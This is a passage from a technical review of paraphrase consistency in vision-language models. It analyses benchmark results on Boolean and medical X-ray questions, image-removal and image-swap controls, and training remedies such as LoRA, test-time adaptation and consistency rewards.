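| Both answers right | 1,174 | 1,354 |
| One right, one wrong | 567 | 1,077 |
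| Both answers wrong | 1,259 | 522 |
| At least one unusable answer | 0 | 47 |

With thinking off, GLM answered "yes" to 78% of the questions. It often answered "yes" to both versions, so both answers were right or both were wrong, depending on the image. With thinking on, it answered "yes" 54% of the time and was right more often, but it didn't reliably give both versions the same answer. The number of pairs with two wrong answers fell by 737, while the number with only one right answer rose by 510. Each extra split pair adds to both accuracy and the conflict rate, as the identity given earlier implies.

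A model that always says "yes" never gives conflicting answers to equivalent questions, and neither does a perfect model, but a model improving from the first to the second will usually give some along the way. At GLM's 63.5% accuracy, independent errors would produce a conflict rate of about 46%. Its actual rate was lower, so its answers to equivalent questions were still somewhat related.

Thinking mode helped most when a few facts could settle the answer:

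| Certificate size | Questions | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1,772 | 45.7% | 82.6% |
| 5–6 | 2,856 | 49.0% | 57.4% |
| 7–10 | 1,372 | 51.4% | 51.6% |

These groups also contain different kinds of conditions, so certificate size may not be the cause. For example, among the simplest chains of short OR conditions, GLM scored 95% on the few questions of size 6 and 69% on those of size 5.

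### Seeing, reading and computing in HOB-VL

Near-chance scores on these questions don't show which step failed. Take the conditions that depend on whether an odd number of ten statements are true. If a model sees each fact correctly with probability $s$, and its errors are independent, perfect logic gives the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1 + (2s-1)^{10}}{2}.$$

At 95% accuracy per fact, that is only 67%. GLM with thinking on scored 52.4% on these questions in the symbolic format, the same score a model with perfect logic would get if it judged each fact correctly 87% of the time. Errors that frequent seem unlikely for plain colored shapes, but Wang and colleagues don't report how well the models judged the ten statements individually.

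A separate HOB-VL task shows that the models could see and combine at least some facts. In each of its 1,000 questions, the model must identify the object in a photograph that meets two to five spatial conditions, such as being left of B and not above it. Guessing would score 16.9%. With thinking off or minimal, models scored up to 43.0%, and all eight did better when the conditions were written in English than in symbols. With thinking on, GLM scored 73.7% in symbols and 72.1% in English.

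On the ten-fact questions, GLM with thinking on did much worse in English than in symbols (51.2% against 63.5%), even though the images were the same. The output limit can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy in English would have been only 60.1% even if every answer that hit the limit had been right. The much longer English text probably made the conditions harder to follow.

HOB-VL doesn't show that multimodal models in general can't handle Boolean questions. Most of the models were small or fast versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and ran with thinking off or minimal. For seven of the eight configurations without full thinking, the prompt also required a one-word answer, so the models couldn't work through a condition in writing. The only model with thinking on had a limit of 4,096 tokens. Wang and colleagues didn't test any leading model with full thinking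 or give a human score for comparison.

A tester could separate the possible causes by using the same questions in three other ways:

- Ask about each of the ten statements on its own, to measure how well the model sees.
- Have the model translate the English condition into symbols, which software can check, to measure how well it reads.
- Supply the symbolic condition and the ten true or false values without an image, to measure how well it computes.

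## What consistency reveals about correctness and use of the image

Answers that stay the same across different wordings of a question are more likely to be right, as the *NaturalBench* results showed. But consistency doesn't prove that a model understood the question or used the image. A model can also be consistent because it makes the same mistake every time, or because it takes its answer from the question and ignores the image.

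### The same mistake every time

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measured how often models repeat the same mistake on text-only questions about finance. Of the wrong answers from two families of leading models, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Errors repeated on every variant therefore made up 47% of all wrong answers, about the same share as for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on *NaturalBench*. No measure based on agreement alone can flag these errors.

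A model can use the image and still be consistently wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four chatbots on eye charts of the letter E turned in different directions. On four of the charts, all 61 letters pointed the same way, so a consistent model should report one direction throughout. Gemini in its fast mode did so in 96% of trials, but its overall accuracy was only 43.0%. It got none of the letters right on the chart where they pointed up, and 1.4% on the chart where they pointed down. Its most common error was to report "right". It read 68.1% of the letters correctly on charts with mixed directions, so it wasn't ignoring the charts.

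### PSF-Med and the blank X-ray

Ignoring the image is a particular risk in medicine, where a model can tell a lot about how likely a disease is from its name. *PSF-Med*, the X-ray benchmark used earlier to illustrate flip rates, tests for this. Sadanandan and Behzadan released the first version in February 2026, with 19,748 questions about X-rays from hospitals in Boston and Spain. GPT-4 reworded each question three to five times. A revised version adds a third collection of X-rays and has 26,850 questions and 92,856 question-rewording pairs. About 81% of the questions ask whether a finding is present.

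The first version gives these flip rates per question, with sampling turned off:

| | Spain | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 26.8% | 9.3% |
| CheXagent | 29.2% | 32.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 15.6% |
| RadFM | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.2% | 35.9% |

The revised version reports a range of 3% to 37% across nine models. Those figures appear to be per rewording and come after a stricter check of the rewordings, so the drop doesn't mean the models improved. MedGemma-4B's 15.6% in Boston corresponds to only 4.8% per rewording. Its rate per question rose with the number of rewordings, from 12.4% for questions with three to 18.2% for those with five.

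Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", produced flip rates of only 6% to 8%. Changing "Is there X?" to a phrasing such as "Can X be identified?" produced rates of 25% to 35%. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute these higher rates partly to how the models react to formal and casual phrasing.

They also replaced the X-ray with a blank image, and separately with another patient's X-ray, for three models. The table covers questions about whether a finding is present. The blank-image flip rates come from a separate breakdown, whose other figures differ from the table's by up to 2.4 points.

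| | MedGemma-27B | MedGemma-4B | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, real X-ray | 9.4% | 18.2% | 28.1% |
| Flip rate, blank image | 15.2% | 44.3% | 29.3% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 85.0% | 66.4% | 71.2% |
| Answer changed with another patient's X-ray | 19.6% | 30.8% | 26.4% |
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 71.2% | 68.4% |

MedGemma-27B had the lowest flip rate and was the least affected by losing the X-ray. Even with a blank image, it flipped less than MedGemma-4B did with a real one. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that some of its consistency may come from the text. That is plausible, but the real X-ray also helped keep both MedGemma models' answers stable, since a blank image raised their flip rates and more than doubled the smaller model's. CheXagent was the least consistent of the three, and its flip rate barely depended on the X-ray.

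The 85% figure is also weaker evidence against the model than it seems. Suppose 15% of X-rays show a finding, and a model reads every X-ray correctly but answers "no" when given a blank image. Its answer will be the same with and without the X-ray in 85% of cases. If the X-ray is replaced with a random patient's, its answer will change in only $2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85$, or 25.5%, of cases. A perfect reader could therefore produce results similar to MedGemma-27B's on both tests, though MedGemma-27B's accuracy shows that it makes mistakes.

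### Consistent and unchanged without the image

In a follow-up, *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) sort individual questions by whether the answer stays the same across wordings and whether it changes when the image is removed. When every wording gets the same answer, they call the case "Dangerous" if that answer stays the same without the image and "Ideal" if it changes.

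The published version of LLaVA-Rad is the extreme case. On 732 questions about the Spanish X-rays, its flip rate was 1.5%, the lowest in the study, and 98.5% of its answers were "Dangerous". Its accuracy was 82.6%, but always answering "yes" would score about 81%. A tester who looked only at accuracy and flip rate would probably have approved it. The same model's flip rate on Spanish X-rays in *PSF-Med* was 58.2%, so the choice of questions and the way answers are read off evidently affect the flip rate a great deal.

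However, these labels need a baseline too. Suppose a model reads X-rays perfectly but answers "yes" to every question when it has no image. If "yes" is right 81% of the time, 81% of the model's answers would fall in the "Dangerous" group. LLaVA-Rad's 98.5% is well above that, so the result still counts against it. But Sadanandan and Behzadan propose flagging any model with more than 50% of its answers in this group, which would also flag the perfect reader.

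"Ideal" answers can still be wrong. On the Spanish X-rays, no model got more than 26.1% of its "Ideal" answers right, and a retrained version of LLaVA-Rad got all 219 of its "Ideal" answers wrong. These answers did depend on the image, but the image presumably led the model away from a "yes" that was usually correct.

Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the flip rate and the "Dangerous" share had a correlation of −0.89. This is partly arithmetic, because a question whose answer flips can't be "Dangerous". Among the consistent questions, the share unaffected by removing the image had a correlation of about −0.57 with the flip rate. Ten data points from two model families are weak evidence for a general trade-off between consistency and use of the image.

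### Pathology answers without the slide

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* provides clearer evidence. In that October 2026 pathology study, rewording changed 8% to 23% of answers without a detectable change in accuracy. This is possible because the changes can cancel out. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right and rewording changes 100 answers. If 40 go from right to wrong, 40 from wrong to right and 20 from one wrong option to another, accuracy stays at 75%.

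SlideChat, a model built to answer questions about whole microscope slides of tissue, was the most stable of the four systems when questions were reworded. On 1,227 multiple-choice questions, it scored 74.82% with the slide and 74.41% without it. Giving it the wrong patient's slide made no detectable difference either. A second slide model, WSI-LLaVA, lost a few points in these tests, so it made some use of the slides.

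The language model SlideChat was built on scored 43.52% without the slides, close to the 40.7% one would get by always choosing the most common letter, so general knowledge alone doesn't explain SlideChat's accuracy. SlideChat scored 31 points higher, and that difference must come from patterns it picked up in training on similar questions. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", SlideChat's accuracy fell below 40.7%.

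### How to take the image away

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the image. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) had models choose driving actions from pictures of a road. The small model SmolVLM chose the same action on 90.3% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but on only 9.7% when the image was missing altogether. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that the model ignores the road, and the second that it depends heavily on the image. The presence of an image affected the model's choices much more than what the image showed.

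The same study measured how often each model's answers differed on an identical image. For Kimi K3 the rate was 79.2%, so a changed answer after a swap would provide almost no evidence about whether the model uses the image.

The result of removing the image also depends on the prompt. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often describe images they haven't been given. On six benchmarks, four of these models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the image was missing and the prompt didn't mention that. When GPT-5.1 was told that there was no image and asked to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. A removal test that asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

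Some of the accuracy that models retain without the image comes from lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with the image would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random without it. Luck also affects the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose, which is to drop every question that any tested model answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five options per question. Three models guessing independently among five options would remove $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions.

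Removing the image is most useful for checking whether the questions require it. When Singla and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to 5% to 9%, so models couldn't answer their questions from the text alone. If models stay accurate without the image, a high score on those questions is weak evidence of visual ability.

### Swaps with a known answer

Swapping images tests more directly how a model uses an image, but a random swap may leave the correct answer unchanged. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, solved this by making two swaps for each question. One swap used another patient's X-ray with the same correct answer, and the other used an X-ray with the opposite answer.

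They looked at the questions that each system had answered correctly with the original X-ray. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share of those answers that change when they should. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stay the same when they should. The main score is

$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR}),$$

which subtracts the unwarranted changes from the warranted ones. It is 100 for a perfect model and 0 for any model that gives a question the same answer whatever the image.

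| | Changed when it should | Changed when it shouldn't | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier (no language model) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Gemma's score differs slightly from the subtraction because it uses only questions with an answer under both swaps.)

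LLaVA-Med said "yes" to every question it answered, so it would pass any rewording test. Randomly swapping the X-rays would have changed about 14% of Mistral's correct answers. These changes had almost nothing to do with what the X-rays showed, though they could be mistaken for modest use of the image. Even the three multimodal models that clearly used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

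Lotfinia and colleagues also ran the removal test, which would have been misleading here. When they replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, those three models said "no" whenever they answered. The models therefore still gave between 25% and 41% of their correct answers, all of them "no", even though the swaps show that they use X-rays.

Accuracy didn't reliably separate the systems either. A medical language model that received only the question scored 55.3% overall, ahead of both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma by 4.5 points.

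### A consistency score without an answer key

The opposite-answer swap requires labelled images. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (May 2026) tries to do without labels. Its Vision-Language Logical Consistency Metric, or VL-LCM, is the score described earlier that compares a multiple-choice answer with separate yes/no checks of each option. With $y_k$ again the probability of accepting option $k$ on its own, it has three components:

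$$S_k = y_k, \qquad N_k = \min_{i \neq k}(1 - y_i), \qquad J_k = \sqrt{S_k N_k}.$$

The sufficient score $S_k$ is high if the model accepts option $k$. The necessary score $N_k$ is high only if the model rejects every other option, and the joint score $J_k$ combines the two. VL-LCM takes the highest value of $\sqrt{m_k J_k}$ over all the options, where $m_k$ is the probability that the model chooses option $k$ in the multiple-choice question.

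The paper gives InternVL-3.5-8B's probabilities for a question about what causes unusual formations on a mountain papaya. The correct answer is "biotic", meaning a living organism.

| Option | $m_k$ | $S_k$ | $N_k$ | $J_k$ | $\sqrt{m_k J_k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abiotic | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Confused | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Biotic | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | **0.82** |
| Normal | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |

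The model chose "biotic" and accepted it on its own, but it also gave "abiotic" a probability of 0.5, which lowers the score to 0.82.

To validate the metric, the paper ranks 11 open models by VL-LCM and compares the result with three scores that do use the answer key. The first is ordinary accuracy. The second, joint accuracy, is the share of questions on which $J_k$ for the correct option exceeds 0.5. The third, F1, is an average of those two that stays low if either is low. The correlations with VL-LCM were:

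| Benchmark | Accuracy | Joint accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegBench (COCO images) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| NegBench (VOC2007 images) | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| ConBench | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MMMU | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| NaturalBench | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| NatConBench | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The paper bases its case mainly on the last column, but those correlations arise partly because the scores share the same answers. Joint accuracy uses the same yes/no answers as VL-LCM, and F1 uses both those and the same multiple-choice answers. For example, a model that accepts every option will do badly on all three scores for the same reason. Accuracy is the fairer comparison because, except on NaturalBench, it doesn't use the yes/no answers. Its correlation with VL-LCM is about 0.55 on ConBench and MMMU, which could easily be chance with only 11 models.

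On ConBench, Gemma 3 12B ranked first on VL-LCM but seventh on accuracy, at 70.8%. The most accurate model, Qwen3-VL-8B at 76.5%, ranked fifth on VL-LCM. VL-LCM therefore isn't a substitute for measuring accuracy, though Gemma might still be the better choice for someone who cares about the yes/no checks.

The paper notes that a consistently wrong model would also pass, as in the earlier example. It reports that when a model's average score on a benchmark exceeds 0.3, more than 80% of the answers that pass both checks are correct. The checks could help reviewers decide which answers to review first, but nearly one in five of those that pass could still be wrong.

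A high VL-LCM also doesn't show that a model used the image, because on multiple-choice questions the image stays the same throughout. The *NaturalBench* version is better in this respect because the model must match two statements with two images. Half of its checks test which statement fits an image, and the other half test which image fits a statement. Even so, a model that always accepts the first statement and rejects the second, whatever the image, would be perfectly consistent on the first half and score zero on the second. By the paper's formulas, it would get 0.5 overall, which is higher than the 0.48 scored by the best of the 11 models.

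Agreement among different models may be a better guide. In the eye-chart study, Wasif and colleagues compared each model's answers with the majority answer across all models, and this agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.998. Agreement is a useful guide only if the majority is usually right, and *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* found consistent wrong answers in both of its model families.

### The controls a consistency test needs

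A rewording test needs at least two further checks, one using an image for which the correct answer is different and one using a question with the opposite meaning. *PSF-Med* excludes pairs such as "Is there X?" and "Is X absent?", which is right for measuring flips, but they would make a useful control. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much the score changes when the caption is reworded, and how often it falls when an object, color or number in the caption is made wrong.

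With the two bus photographs used earlier, a small test could look like this:

| | Photo A: two red buses, one blue | Photo B: two blue buses, one red |
|---|---|---|
| "Are there two red buses?" | yes | no |
| "Does the image show two red buses?" | yes | no |
| "Is the number of red buses different from two?" | no | yes |

A model that ignores the image gives the same answer across each row. One that always says "yes" fails in every row, and one that overlooks the word "different" gets the last row backwards. Random guessing has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six answers right. Asking each question several times would show how much of any change in the answers comes from random sampling, and asking them without the image would show whether the model can answer from the text alone.

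An answer key is still necessary. A model that mistook red for blue would count one red bus in photo A and two in photo B. All six of its answers would be wrong, even though it would give the same answer to both wordings, change its answer when the photograph changed, and reverse its answer when the meaning of the question was reversed.

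## Why rewording changes answers, and attempts to prevent it

A model answers a yes/no question with whichever of the two words gets the higher probability. The margin is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$m = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}).$$

Rewording a yes/no question shifts the margin, which is the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no", and the answer flips if the margin crosses zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, found an average shift of 1.63 in MedGemma-4B on 158 yes/no questions about X-rays from Boston. A shift of that size can lower the probability of "yes" from 95% to 79%, which leaves the answer unchanged, or from 60% to 23%, which flips it.

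Rewording is therefore most likely to change the answer when the model is almost undecided. The size of the shift also varies, which may be why, in Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the model's confidence only weakly predicted whether its answer would stay the same after rewording.

### A feature that moves the margin

To find out what shifts the margin, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They collected 158 cases (not the 158 questions above) in which MedGemma-4B gave opposite answers to two wordings of a question about the same X-ray. They then compared the features active for each wording at layer 17, about halfway through the network, just before the model answered.

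In one case, "Is there pleural effusion?" had a margin of 8.75, a confident "yes", while "Is pleural fluid present?" had a margin of −0.625, a hesitant "no". Feature 3818 rose from 0 for the first wording to 268 for the second. When the researchers subtracted that change from the activations for the second wording, the margin rose to 2.0, which recovered 28% of the shift and changed the answer back to "yes".

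It is less clear what the feature responds to. The paper's introduction says it responds to formal or casual phrasing, but the tests don't support that. The casual "Does this show pneumothorax?" activated the feature strongly, and the formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" didn't activate it at all. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the feature separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. But the feature was also at 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is there evidence of mass?", which both ask whether a finding is present.

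The March 2026 paper reports this intervention for only one of the 158 cases, and that case was unusual because its margin shifted by nearly six times the average. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with ten other features and recovered 8%. But they chose features that had barely changed in this case, so removing the change could hardly have had much effect. Features that had changed as much as feature 3818 would have been a stricter control.

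In the April version of *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the intervention on all 158 cases. It recovered 45% of the margin on average and fully reversed 15% of the flips. Holding the feature at a fixed value while the model answered questions reduced the flip rate by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

These results support the claim that the feature contributes to flips in this model, but 85% of the flips remained, so they don't show that it is the main cause. The estimates may also be too high because the researchers picked the feature using the same cases. They checked that the wordings were equivalent by requiring a text similarity above 0.95, but this kind of measure can also give high scores to contradictory sentences.

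### Attention and the format of the question

Flips may also be related to attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. On 200 Spanish X-rays in which radiologists had marked the relevant area, that area received 8.4% of the attention when the answer flipped and 14.2% when it didn't. This is only a correlation, and both the flips and the lower attention might occur because some X-rays are harder to read.

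Fan and colleagues tested attention more directly, though they varied the format of questions rather than their wording. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the relevant region of the image received 19% of the attention for open questions, 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple-choice questions. When they shifted attention within the image back towards that region, accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on *GQA* and by 2.0 to 2.9 points on V\*, a test of small details in high-resolution images.

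They call the misplaced attention the main cause of inconsistency between formats. The gains seem too small to support that claim, since models lost more than 15% of their correct answers when the format changed. The intervention also used the object's known location, which might have helped with open questions too.

Rewording a question within one format seems to change less inside the model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced whether answers depended on information in the image tokens or on information that had already moved into the text tokens. The main route stayed the same under four rewordings of each task, but for recognition tasks it differed between multiple-choice and open questions. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues reworded their questions about color, the scores inside the three smaller models changed from layer to layer in nearly the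 same way, with correlations of about 0.96.

A plausible reading is that rewording mostly tips close decisions, while a change of format can alter how the model uses the image.

### Training for agreement and accuracy

Sadanandan and Behzadan's remedy uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights alone. It has four steps:

1. Add the matrices to layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma-4B's language model. They amount to about 0.1% of its parameters.
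2. Take 500 pairs of equivalent yes/no questions with known answers.
3. For each pair, compute the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" under both wordings, $p$ and $p'$.
4. Adjust the added matrices to reduce a loss that penalizes both disagreement and wrong answers.

If $y$ is the correct answer, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p \,\|\, p') + D(p' \,\|\, p)\right] - \lambda\left[\log p(y) + \log p'(y)\right].$$

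The first part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The second part is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The researchers set $\lambda$, the weight of the second part, to 1.

They had first tried training on agreement alone. Within one pass through the data, the model was answering "yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%. A constant answer makes the first part of the loss zero without any need to read the X-ray or the question. The table shows how the second part helps, for a model that gives each of its answers a probability of 90%:

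| Answers to the two wordings | Disagreement | Inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| One right, one wrong | 1.76 | 2.41 | 4.17 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

With a $\lambda$ below 0.8, training would penalize two wrong answers less than one right and one wrong, so it could reward the model for making its errors match. In general, if the model gives each of its answers a probability of $c$, this happens when $\lambda$ is below $2c - 1$, which is impossible at $\lambda = 1$.

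On the 158 test questions, flips fell from 23 (14.6%) to 7 (4.4%), a reduction of 69.6%. The average shift in the margin fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions that could easily be due to chance.

The benefit carried over only partly to Spanish X-rays, which weren't in the training data. On a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

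On a validation set, LoRA training in layers 15 to 19, around feature 3818, reduced the average margin shift by 80%. Training in layers 0 to 10 reduced it by 86%, and training in layers 5 to 9, which the researchers describe as a random choice, reduced it by 84%. Because the training worked better away from the feature, its success is not evidence that feature 3818 causes most flips.

The April version of *PSF-Med* compares two LoRA versions on larger sets of questions. Each cell gives accuracy and then the flip rate, which appears to be per rewording:

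| | Boston | Spain | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 88.3%, 6.7% | 59.0%, 13.1% | 57.2%, 12.7% |
| LoRA in layers 15–19 | 89.9%, 4.2% | 82.1%, 7.5% | 74.7%, 8.5% |
| LoRA in all 34 layers | 84.3%, 3.3% | 40.0%, 10.3% | 53.5%, 5.8% |

LoRA in all layers made the model more consistent but less accurate on all three sets. The narrower version improved both, although its jump from 59.0% to 82.1% in Spain may be misleading. In a smaller set of Spanish questions from the same researchers, about 81% of the correct answers were "yes". If the larger set is similar, saying "yes" more often could explain much of the jump. That would also fit the gain of only 3 points on the balanced set.

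### Adjusting the model for each question

The test-time method of Chou and colleagues needs no training set and no correct answers. It changes the model's own weights for each test item, as follows:

1. The model answers $K$ versions of the item, such as three wordings of one question.
2. Software groups answers with similar spelling and takes the most frequent answer in the largest group as the target, $\hat{y}$.
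3. The weights move a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.
4. The process repeats, usually for one to four steps. An adaptive version keeps the step at which the answers were most alike.

The loss again has two parts, but neither involves the correct answer:

$$L = \alpha \cdot \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left[\text{CE}(p_i, p_j) + \text{CE}(p_j, p_i)\right] + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \text{CE}(\hat{y}, p_k).$$

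Here $p_k$ stands for the model's word probabilities for version $k$, and CE is cross-entropy, which is low when two distributions favor the same words. The first part pulls the versions towards one another, and the second pulls them all towards the target. The best weights were $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$.

The table shows the effect of the adaptive version on the reworded questions in *MM-R³*:

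| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.2% | 39.6% | 48.6% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42.9% | 44.7% | 49.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 66.7% | 72.1% | 65.8% | 93.6% |
| InternVL3 | 43.5% | 44.3% | 46.9% | 76.9% |
| Idefics2 | 53.2% | 54.1% | 64.5% | 66.0% |

Consistency rose much more than accuracy for every model except Idefics2, which barely changed. These scores are inflated because the method trained each model to agree on the same wordings that the test compared. When Chou and colleagues adapted the models on one set of wordings and tested them on another, Qwen2-VL's consistency still rose 15 points, but to 81.1% instead of 93.6%.

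Nearly all the improvement comes from the target answer. In a separate test on LLaVA-NeXT, the first part of the loss alone raised consistency from 52.3% to 52.9%, the second alone raised it to 85.6%, and both together raised it to 90.2%. The method therefore works much like a majority vote. A system could also take a majority vote among its answers to the different wordings and return the winning answer for all of them, which would give perfect consistency without changing the weights.

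The most common answer can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the model was given four restyled versions of a photograph of a TV studio. It described two as a living room, one as an office and one, almost correctly, as a studio with a camera and lights. After the adjustment, all four answers described a living room.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) gives a general condition for this problem. In an idealized setting where training makes answers with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely, the chance of a correct answer rises if reward and correctness are positively correlated and falls if they are negatively correlated. When the most common answer is wrong, rewarding popularity makes the model less accurate. The paper's remedy is a trained judge that checks each candidate answer against the image.

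The test-time method also requires much more computation than an ordinary answer. With three wordings and four steps, the adaptive version generates 15 answers and makes 12 training passes for a single item. Someone has to supply the rewordings, and the method can't run on models whose weights aren't available.

A version of LLaVA-1.5 that Chou and colleagues had trained on *MM-R³* data with ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate than the test-time version but less consistent. It reached 42.6% accuracy and 63.8% consistency on the reworded questions.

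### Rewarding agreement

In *Be Consistent!*, Jing and colleagues use reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 wrote two linked questions, with answers, for each of 5,000 photographs. The model being trained then gives eight answers to each question. Each answer earns a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{con}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

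The accuracy reward $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for an answer that matches GPT-4.1's and 0 otherwise. The consistency reward $r_{\text{con}}$ is 1 if the answer and its partner, an answer to the linked question, are both right or both wrong:

| | Partner right | Partner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 1.5 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 0.5 |

A right answer always receives a higher reward than a wrong one. With the consistency reward alone, two wrong answers would receive as much as two right ones. Even so, a model trained on only that reward improved greatly, which Jing and colleagues present as a gain achieved without an accuracy reward.

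This is probably because the model was already right more often than not. If its partner answer is right with probability $q$, a right answer gets an average reward of $q$ and a wrong one gets $1 - q$, so right answers get more reward whenever $q$ is above one half. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got both questions right for 33.2% of the pairs in ConVBench and exactly one right for 58.1%, so its accuracy on single questions was about 62%. On questions where the model is usually wrong, the same reward would push it further towards the wrong answer. The consistency reward also needs labels, because it uses GPT-4.1's answers to decide whether each answer is right.

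The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with V\*Bench as a test on other kinds of questions:

| | Consistent | Both right | V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 33.2% | 64.4% |
| Supervised training, same questions | 72.6% | 67.0% | 57.7% |
| Consistency reward only | 67.1% | 61.7% | 75.5% |
| Both rewards, $\gamma = 0.3$ | 67.4% | 60.3% | 76.3% |
| Both rewards, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 69.3% | 64.4% | 80.2% |
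| Trained on other data | 49.9% | 41.7% | 75.4% |

Training with both rewards doubled the share of pairs with two right answers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, that share also rose, from 32.8% to 66.8%. The share with two wrong answers fell from 20.6% to 6.5%, so the increase in agreement came from correct answers.

The consistency reward's contribution is less clear. Ordinary supervised training without that reward produced slightly more agreement on ConVBench. The training questions resemble the test questions because language models wrote both from similar instructions, so any training on them helps with that test.

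Reinforcement learning scored much higher on V\*Bench than supervised training did, but most of that gain also appeared after training on other data. Jing and colleagues label the $\gamma = 0.3$ version as lacking the consistency reward, but it still has a smaller one. That version scored 4 points lower on V\*Bench, a difference of about 8 of the 191 questions, which could be chance.

### More wordings and hints about negation

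A simpler approach is to add reworded questions to the training data. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Semantic Gaps*, used Gemini 1.5 Flash to write ten rewordings of each question in two medical datasets. One model, MUMC, had described the shape of a kidney as "irregular", "circular" or "yes", depending on the wording.

After training on the expanded datasets, three models answered more consistently, and their accuracy, averaged over each group of rewordings, rose by about 12 points. But Ma and colleagues compared them with models that hadn't trained on the expanded datasets, so some of the gain may come from extra training on the subject matter. The same language model also generated the training and test questions from the same instructions, so the results don't show how well the models would handle rewordings by doctors.

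Cai and colleagues add a hint to the prompt for negated questions, without changing the model. Their Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting, published in October 2026, reduces a question such as "Which animal is not standing?" to a pattern, "Which X is not Y?" The model receives three questions with a similar pattern and writes a one-sentence strategy for answering them. The prompt then includes the pattern and the strategy, which the system saves for later questions of the same type.

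InternVL3-8B gained the most on *NegVQA*, rising from 65.1% to 79.1%. However, many of the strategies tell the model to choose the incorrect option, which works because *NegVQA* questions have only two options. For three 8-billion-parameter models, average accuracy was 69.6% with no hint, 74.2% with a randomly chosen pattern and strategy, and 77.0% with the matching ones, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on the hint fitting the question.

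### Agreement, accuracy and use of the image

A successful remedy should improve accuracy and agreement without making the model rely less on the image. The table compares what the studies found:

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Use of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing feature 3818 | slightly lower | higher | reported as higher |
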